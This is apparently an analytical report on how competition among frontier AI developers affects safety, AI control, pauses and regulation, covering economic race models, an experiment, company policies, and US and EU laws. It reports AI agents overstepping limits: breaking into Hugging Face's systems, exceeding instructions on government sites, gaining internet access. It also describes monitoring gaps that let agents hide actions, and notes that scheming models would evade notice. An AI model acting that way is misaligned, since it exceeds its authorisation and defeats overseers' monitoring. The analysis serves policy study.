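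Armstrong and colleagues seem to imply the opposite, since in their model knowledge adds to the danger. But their teams choose only once, so they may respond to knowledge by skimping on safety and cannot use it to enforce restraint, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises another study, which found that publishing capabilities reduces risk unless the rivalry is intense and cutting corners nearly guarantees a win. Frontier developers watch each other for years and change their plans, so the case for disclosure is probably stronger.

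Disclosure does not stop firms from racing if they think the danger is small, and firms may race even when they think it is very large. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

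Restraint by one firm looks more promising in the same model. If a company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. In Gan's baseline, rivals also slow down when one developer cuts its research sharply. His figures suggest that the response is weak, but they depend on the size of the prize, which he assumed.

### Whether developers spend cheaper safety on speed

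Much control research aims to achieve safety with fewer resources, and a developer might use what it saves to go faster. In Gan's model, if each month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. But the lower risk leads developers to raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66%. In the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. Most of the benefit remains, which is a good reason to continue such research even during a race.

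In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to pace themselves. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can sustain pacing at much lower levels of danger. Firms that pace then move at speed 0.9 instead of 0.5, using all the extra safety progress to go faster. This does no harm, because they never pass the threshold. But if the hazard grows steadily with distance above the threshold, firms can still race when the danger is low enough, however fast safety advances.

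Jensen and colleagues study a change in the price of computing power, which developers can use for either safety or performance. In their model, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster improve with the computing power it spends on safety and worsen as its system becomes more capable. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies those odds by

2^(α − θβ)

where α and β now measure how well safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. With α = β = 0.5, doubling everything improves the odds by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsens them by 16% if θ is 1.5. Cheaper computing power therefore makes a race between identical developers safer only if θ is less than α/β.

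Jensen and colleagues find that a government subsidy for just the more careful developer often increases risk when that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, since the rival may cut corners to keep up. A subsidy so large that nobody else can compete brings the risk close to zero, but only if the subsidised developer gains nothing from extra performance once it has won. They checked these results by computer for many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

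### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also increase spending on safety, if the company that pays for it gets the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that use it. For example, the firms could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency with fewer such accidents loses less from damage to its reputation, so its costs fall and it can take business from the others. Each agency therefore generally invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

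The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. In the main version of the model it pays nothing for accidents. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, but the provider recovers only part of that value when it bargains over access fees. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest too little, both for the industry's profit and for the wider market. A legal minimum for safety would raise investment, though a strict one might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

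The model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the language model less useful, which removes the tradeoff central to the race models. Each accident in the model hurts the firm responsible, whereas a catastrophe hurts everyone, so a developer cannot win customers from its rivals by preventing one.

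Some control measures prevent both kinds of harm. Most of the events flagged by Google DeepMind's prototype monitor were ordinary mistakes, and customers will pay to have fewer of those. Competition could therefore help fund monitoring to the extent that monitoring reduces such mistakes, but Tsoy's result gives no reason to expect competition to fund a measure that is useful only against a scheming model.

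### What the models leave out about control

None of these models includes AI control. Each reduces safety to a single quantity, such as a level of precaution or a stock of knowledge, and has no monitors, permissions or human reviewers. The AI is not a player in any of the games and never tries to get around the safety measures, so the models cannot show control failing as AI systems become better at attacking it.

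In Gan's equation, control would mainly reduce h(F), the danger of having a model in use, and perhaps also the danger from training. Suppose it halved both at every level of capability without slowing anyone down. If developers kept to their original speed, H would fall from 1.39 to 0.69 and the risk from 75% to 50%. But a month of delay would also remove only half as much hazard, about 4.1% instead of 8.3%, so developers would no longer have a reason to stop at 50% research. By Gan's equations, they would go to the 95% limit and the risk would be about 57%, so competition would cancel a little over a quarter of control's benefit even though control slowed no one down.

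Gan's model omits one way that control slows a developer down. In the model, capability research speeds up because AI does more of it, and restricting what AI may do inside a company would slow that research. Control also protects people only while it is running, whereas Gan's developers keep their safety knowledge permanently. A real developer can reduce a monitor's coverage in the week a rival announces a better AI model, so competition might erode control faster than it erodes safety research.

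The models also place the danger too late for studying control, which matters most during internal deployment. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster can happen only after a team has won. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden models, a new AI model creates no risk until the firm deploys it publicly.

In these formal models, catastrophe comes without warning and ends the game. Developers never have a smaller incident to learn from, and they never catch a scheming AI in time to stop it. The models therefore cannot represent OpenAI's 11-day halt in September 2026, which followed a smaller incident. If governments appear at all, they impose a rule, provide a subsidy or run a cautious public project, and no model includes a government customer that wants the capability sooner.

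## What developers have done under competitive pressure

Unlike the players in the formal models, real people and companies may not calculate their best choice. Two researchers have run a small racing game with volunteers. In 2026, with very large sums at stake, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to slow down.

### A racing game with volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people, recruited online, played a game in pairs. Each player acted as a company competing with the other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player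 who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

Players also earned points in each round:

| Player's choice | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe gave a player a higher payoff whatever the opponent did. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

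Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe gets 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4. Because that player has a 10% chance of losing all those points, the average is about 99. The temptation to choose Unsafe is therefore strong even in the most dangerous version of the game, although two players who choose it in every round can each expect only about 7 points.

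Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but players facing a maximum of 60% and players facing 90% chose Unsafe almost equally often. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe.

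The two researchers then searched the data for other patterns, which gives weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have. The opponent's last move mattered most. Among players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

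### What the game can show about companies

Every participant raced against a rival under the same rules. Without a comparison group that raced alone or for a smaller prize, the experiment cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices. It also cannot show that one player's choice caused the other's, since both depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI takeover would hurt everyone. The players also had no employees who might resign, no board and no regulator, and they could not talk to each other or sign an agreement.

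A reasonable hypothesis from the game is still that companies copy what they see their rivals do. Copying can spread caution as well as risk, and Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent played it. They also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk was 90%, the best strategy was to begin with Safe and then copy the opponent. At 10% and 60%, it was better to begin with Unsafe. If companies behave this way, visible restraint will spread only where each company thinks it has a lot to lose from its own recklessness.

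### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has now made part of its safety policy depend on what its rivals do. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, had no such condition. It required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

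Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause. Anthropic said it was responding to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

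Gan's model supports only part of this argument. In the model, restraint by one developer still lowered the risk, though by much less than a common rule would. Anthropic goes further and argues that a company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe. That is true only if a careful company at the frontier does something valuable that its rivals would not do in its place, such as safety research that everyone can use. Anthropic believes it does, but it has a stake in the answer.

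The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Both lists include AI control. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets inside a company will not commit sabotage leading towards a global catastrophe. It expects such an argument to rely on monitoring, restricted access and code review. Anthropic itself promises only to describe its models, its monitoring and the remaining risk in regular public reports. It expects to meet the industry standard too but offers no guarantee.

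Anthropic's own plan becomes more demanding once AI can automate research on a large scale. The company says it will then reach an "eyes on everything" state, keeping logs of all critical AI development work and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This part of the plan does not depend on competitors. The rewrite therefore preserved more of the commitment to monitor than of the commitment to pause, perhaps because a company can monitor its models without halting development.

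Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains a promise to delay in two situations. Both involve highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as models that can replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or that are part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

- If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
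- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their standard.

Anthropic makes no such promise for when a careless rival is close behind, which is where much of the danger in the race models arises. For that case, the company writes only that "we would strongly consider pausing". It first added language of this kind in April and called the change mostly a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. That is true, but being free to pause does not commit the company to doing so.

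Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start if it had meant one, and called the change massive. Karnofsky is right about what the policy's text allowed, but I think the commenter has the stronger argument about how an ordinary reader would have understood the pledge. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers an oversimplification but not wrong.

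The timing somewhat supports the Journal's view. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Once a model crossed the threshold, the old policy would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, so the policy was close to becoming burdensome when Anthropic replaced it. Karnofsky and his colleagues may still have believed the reasons they gave.

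### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Since April 2025, under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective.

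These conditions make sense for misuse, because withholding dangerous help does less good if criminals can already get it from a rival's model. They make much less sense for misalignment, because a company's own control measures are almost as useful when a rival's are weak. Suppose two companies each run a model with an independent 10% chance of causing a takeover. The combined risk is 19%, and it falls to 10% if one company makes its model safe and the other changes nothing.

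OpenAI's condition is also easier to check than Anthropic's. A release is public, so outsiders would know when OpenAI could invoke its exception. Anthropic's promises depend on how far ahead it is and how well its competitors contain their models, and much of that information is secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause about rivals may be changed or removed.

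### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI began the rewrite because of two events that summer. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and soon afterwards OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training. Axios reported in August on a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the deployment of the company's latest models. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

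The pause was temporary, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds a continuing computing overhead of about 20%. That is twice the share of budget Shlegeris assumed when planning his control research, though the figures are not directly comparable because the overhead may apply only to the work OpenAI monitors. Even so, 20% is a large overhead for a company short of computing power, and OpenAI accepted it within about five weeks of the break-in.

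OpenAI accepted a delay and paid more, but it kept the model. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so, and announced that it would release Astra with stronger safeguards.

Whether haste led to the break-in is still in dispute, and no court has yet tested California's accusations against OpenAI. Poor judgement or an honest mistake can also cause an incident at a company that isn't rushing.

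### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused work on its frontier models again in September, this time more broadly. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October.

Journalists have given different reasons for the pause. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) wrote that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer, though they do not appear to have exposed any private information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that gained limited internet access in September.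 The second explanation fits the dates better. If the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, it began around 20 September, five days before the disclosure about government websites. But OpenAI may have paused in stages and announced only the last one.

A company that pauses when its own staff notice a problem shows more restraint than one that pauses on the day of an embarrassing headline. Judging by the dates, OpenAI seems to have paused because its staff noticed a problem, though it was already under pressure from lawmakers, the press and its own recent history.

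OpenAI told Condon it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause it used AI agents to test its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training three weeks before announcing on 23 October that it had done so. Its rivals and the public did not know when the pause had ended, so they could not easily have used it as a signal to hold back too.

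OpenAI directly lost 11 days of work on its best models, in addition to losing live internet access in training for the long term. It has not published the cost in dollars, and it expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The test results were enough to stop the release, though the model had caused no harm outside the company. OpenAI lost whatever the model would have earned and any advantage from releasing it first, but it could still sell the earlier Astra, so it probably lost less than it seems.

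### Anthropic's winter delay

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

The 14-day wait is the most relevant of these to AI control because it gives people time to examine a model before it can influence its successors. It also reduces the advantage of internal deployment. If Anthropic trained a new research model every three months (an invented figure), each would sit unused for about 15% of the time until the next one arrived.

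Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delays costly but gave no figure. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that the company has also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and will move more than 100 others. Anthropic will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied.

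Amodei says that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had been moving in this direction for at least a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a roadmap of 19 October in which the company treats the speed of research as a policy question in its own right. Still, the decision came after six months in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported that models in testing had done things their developers had not intended or had forbidden.

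Anthropic also had investors to consider when it announced the delay. It had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier, and a newly listed company has an obvious reason not to announce that its next product will be late. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. We can't tell from that fall how the delay affected the company's value, because investors were selling AI shares in general.

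In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also sets out these steps, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He cites the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, and his belief that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks why anyone should expect the company to notice in time, and finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can build such systems safely.

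### How far competition explains their choices

One could read this record as evidence that competition prevents burdensome safety steps. Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise, explicitly citing its rivals, and OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor is careless. OpenAI's pauses after serious incidents lasted days or weeks, and the company continued towards releasing a model with critical hacking abilities.

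The other reading is that developers do accept delay and expense once an incident makes the danger visible. OpenAI stopped training twice in three months, took on expensive monitoring and shelved a model. These events and Anthropic's delay do not fit the simple claim that competition prevents any developer from slowing down. Anthropic's delay would use almost half of a three-month lead if it held back the company's progress by the full six weeks, though the real loss is probably smaller because other research continued.

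The second reading explains more of what happened in 2026, but competition still seems to have limited how much the companies would give up. An incident changes what executives believe about the risk and how much trouble they expect from lawmakers, customers and courts, but their nearest competitor remains just as close. That would explain why both companies chose measures with an end date or a bearable running cost, and why both have asked for rules that would also bind their rivals.

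Competition can also reward caution. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The evidence is his own account, however, and he has a strong reason to believe it. thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice in order to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic draws others into racing for capability and that its safety standard is still far too low.

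Both readings rest on few cases. All the halts described here were at two companies, and most of the details come from those companies' own announcements. Companies have reason to publicize their pauses and to keep quiet about pauses they considered but rejected. Google and Meta also reported incidents, and a fair comparison would need to include what they stopped, what they considered stopping but didn't, and how close they believed their rivals were.

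Relying on incidents poses a further difficulty for AI control, because a scheming model would try to avoid notice. OpenAI could respond to the break-in and the September escape because people noticed them. The worst failures may come without the kind of warning that has prompted companies to act so far.

Outside reviewers can sometimes give that warning first. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

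## What laws and audits require of developers

METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring because OpenAI chose to let them examine it. A law can require a company and its competitors to give outside reviewers access.

A common rule keeps a careful developer from falling behind the other companies it covers. Rivals that are abroad or too small to be covered still gain an advantage.

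A rule can also oblige developers to show evidence and punish those who fail, and these two features work together. A company that thinks only about money will comply if

p × F > C

where p is the chance that a regulator notices a violation, F is the fine and C is what compliance costs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a control measure costs $100 million a year and a regulator has an even chance of noticing its absence. The fine then has to exceed $200 million. If good records raise the chance of detection to 90%, a fine of about $111 million is enough. Few executives think only about money, but a small fine with little chance of detection adds hardly anything to whatever other reasons they have.

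To judge whether a law or a promise will get developers to carry out control, it helps to ask whether it covers internal deployment, whether it requires control measures or only disclosure, who checks compliance, and what happens if the developer fails to comply.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes much of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

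- Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and repairs any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

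The first layer is effectively a promise of AI control, though it does not use the term. It applies during training, so it covers models that a company has not released. But the quoted wording does not distinguish internal deployment from release to customers, so a company could claim to comply while only lightly monitoring its own use of a finished model.

The checking is weaker because each company chooses its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass after very different tests. Gan observes that companies also don't have to publish the results, and in his model the accord does nothing to slow the race.

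A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord. Basu (2026) of Axios, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". General law may still give the promise a little force, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. But a case over whether a monitor was good enough would be hard to bring.

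The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm analysis, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute would carry less antitrust risk because a government would set the standard and the companies would follow it.

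Congress is considering such a statute, the FRONTIER Act, which according to Crowell & Moring contains many of the accord's principles, including strong internal risk management and independent evaluation. The accord doesn't commit anyone to support the act, and says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". President Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, and three years later the federal government still relies on such commitments.

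### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, deals directly with AI control, though it is known as a transparency law. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, it mainly requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Under the statute, a large developer's framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk.

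SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, but does not prescribe any control measure. A company that promises in its framework to monitor its internal agents and then stops is breaking the law. But the company can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A rule like this would have barred Anthropic from ignoring its pledge to pause while the pledge was in force, but not from dropping the pledge.

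Under the law, a reportable incident includes a case where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is close to a description of a developer catching a model scheming. Lesser failures may fall outside the definition. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test and injured nobody, so it isn't obvious that a similar break-in would count.

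The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. In the invented example, a violation with a 50% chance of detection would carry an expected fine of at most $500,000, while the control measure would cost $100 million. The state's attorney general would have to prove many separate violations before the fines alone made compliance worthwhile. SB 53 probably has more effect through the disclosures it requires and the employees it protects.

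In September 2026 California added two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate the people who perform audits. CBS News quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the state cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework", but neither law forces a developer to hire an auditor.

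AB 1405 creates a mandatory register of AI auditors. An auditor may not have interests likely to impair its objectivity and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the matter under review at the audited company in the previous 12 months. These rules are useful because the same few hundred people move between developers and evaluation groups, but the rules will also shrink an already small supply of qualified auditors.

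SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-credentialed Independent Verification Organizations. A developer might hire one because, under one of the two laws, an audit can help reduce its legal liability for harm. If a company faces a 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment and expects an audit to cut the damages by a quarter, the audit is worth $5 million a year, before counting any improvement in safety. The company gets that benefit from passing, so it would prefer a lenient auditor, and the state's credentials matter mainly as a safeguard against lenient auditors.

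The audits covered by California's two laws concern the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore check whether a developer follows the internal-use section of its SB 53 framework. If the framework leaves out a valuable control measure, the developer could pass the audit without using it.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The law creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois went further with SB 315, the only law in Crowell & Moring's survey of recent state laws that requires safety audits. When audits are compulsory, careless developers have to pay for them just as cautious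 ones do, whereas under California's system they can decline.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. The developer must test the model (including adversarially), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Act's introductory notes list control problems "relating to alignment with human intent" among these risks.

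The duty to reduce risk goes beyond disclosure, but the Act lets developers choose their measures. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. It lists loss of control among the risks they must assess, and its security provisions treat a model that copies itself to outside systems or commits sabotage as a kind of insider threat. The reasoning behind AI control is very similar. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, which it was free to do because developers may show compliance by other means.

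The European Commission checks compliance. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Even with a one-in-five chance of detection, a fine of that size would outweigh the cost of the control measure in the invented example.

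Internal deployment is the main gap. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and its introductory notes exclude models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Once a model is on the market, the developer must also consider risks that arose during its development. But a company that used its best research model only internally could argue that the Act did not apply to that model. For instance, if OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra only internally, the Act's coverage might depend on whether the Commission treated it as a version of the Astra that OpenAI had already released.

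The United Kingdom has no comparable law. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not passed it. The UK's AI Security Institute has given the country considerable expertise by testing frontier models, but it does so by agreement with developers and cannot require them to take part. In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, commits the country to strengthening partnerships, research and institutions such as the AI Security Institute.

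### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit outside evaluators. These evaluators can examine models that the developer has not released and may never release, so they cover internal deployment better than most laws do.

The company chooses the evaluators and sets the terms, and they have no power to require a control measure. If they find a serious fault, they can tell the company and publish what the agreement allows. That may embarrass the company into acting, but it is harder to say whether it would when a repair would delay an important model, because nobody has yet seen such a case.

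US government examiners work full-time at the largest banks, which didn't invite them and cannot end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. By contrast, Apollo Research's team at OpenAI is due to stay for four months, after which OpenAI decides whether anyone replaces it.

California may move towards firmer requirements. Mondaq reports that an executive order Newsom issued on 18 September raises the possibility of placing Independent Verification Organizations on site at frontier companies and advancing a government-verified "kill switch". If such a plan became law, the state would give evaluators their access. They might also have to choose between helping a company design a repair and certifying it later, because a covered auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work.

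### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety, eventually with full safety cases, before continuing reinforcement learning. This requirement would apply very early. A model gains many of its abilities to act on its own during this training, so a review before release, or even before internal deployment, may come after a dangerous model already exists.

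The proposed safety-case rule would also halt training unless the developer could show why it should continue, whereas the accord lets training continue unless somebody inside the company stops it. The rule would not name particular control measures, but a developer whose model might be scheming would find it hard to write a convincing case without describing some.

The rule's weakness is that somebody would have to judge whether a given safety case was good enough. If the developer judges, the rule adds little to its existing reviews. A regulator would need staff who understand the training and can answer quickly. If a training run had four reviews of two weeks each, it would lose eight weeks. That would be a serious disadvantage for a developer that faced the reviews alone, but a much smaller one if every rival faced them too. Greenblatt's doubts about safety cases also apply here, since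 a weak case may not lead anyone to halt a company that wants to continue.

### How the requirements compare

| Requirement | Reaches internal deployment? | Requires control measures? | Who checks? | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes during training, unclear afterwards | Yes, in broad terms | Company team, board committee and an auditor the company picks | No penalty |
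| EU AI Act | Mostly only if the model is also on the market | Risks must fall, by means the developer chooses | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover, restriction or recall |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only those in the company's own framework | State officials, largely from company reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Only where another state law does | No | An outside auditor, if the company hires one | No penalty for going without an audit |
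| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly as SB 53 | Broadly as SB 53 | New state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | No | Evaluators the company picks | Findings published, with some cuts |
| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | Yes, from training onwards | Only as needed to make the case | Not settled | Training stops |

No row in the table combines the strongest penalties with the best access to internal systems. The Commission could fine a developer hundreds of millions of euros but may have no authority over a model that stays inside the company. The evaluators at OpenAI can see such a model but cannot impose fines. A developer could satisfy every binding rule in the table with a published framework, a compliant public model and very modest monitoring of its own research agents.

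Several of these duties are new or have not yet taken effect. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the California State Senate, SB 813 takes effect the same day. AB 1405's compulsory registration starts in 2029, though Mondaq reports that Newsom's order brings forward some of the deadlines in SB 813 and AB 1405 by about a year.

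So far, enforcement appears to consist of investigations and lawsuits, with no announced fine against a frontier developer under any of these AI laws. Crowell & Moring says state attorneys general, the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and congressional committees are investigating alleged harms increasingly aggressively. California's suit against OpenAI may show what a court expects of a developer's control measures, but it will probably take years. Until then, companies have to guess how seriously regulators will take a control failure that harms no one.

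### Whether audits reward the wrong things

The usual objection to audits is that companies will improve whatever the auditor can see. An auditor can easily confirm that a monitor exists, that staff sign off on its alerts and that it covers a certain share of activity. It is much harder to tell whether the monitor would catch a model that was trying to evade it.

The monitor in the earlier example reviewed half of all activity and caught 45% of the misbehaviour. If an auditor reported only coverage, the company could switch to a cheaper monitor that reviews everything but catches only 40% of misbehaviour. The audit would look far better because coverage had doubled, even though the company would catch less misbehaviour than before.

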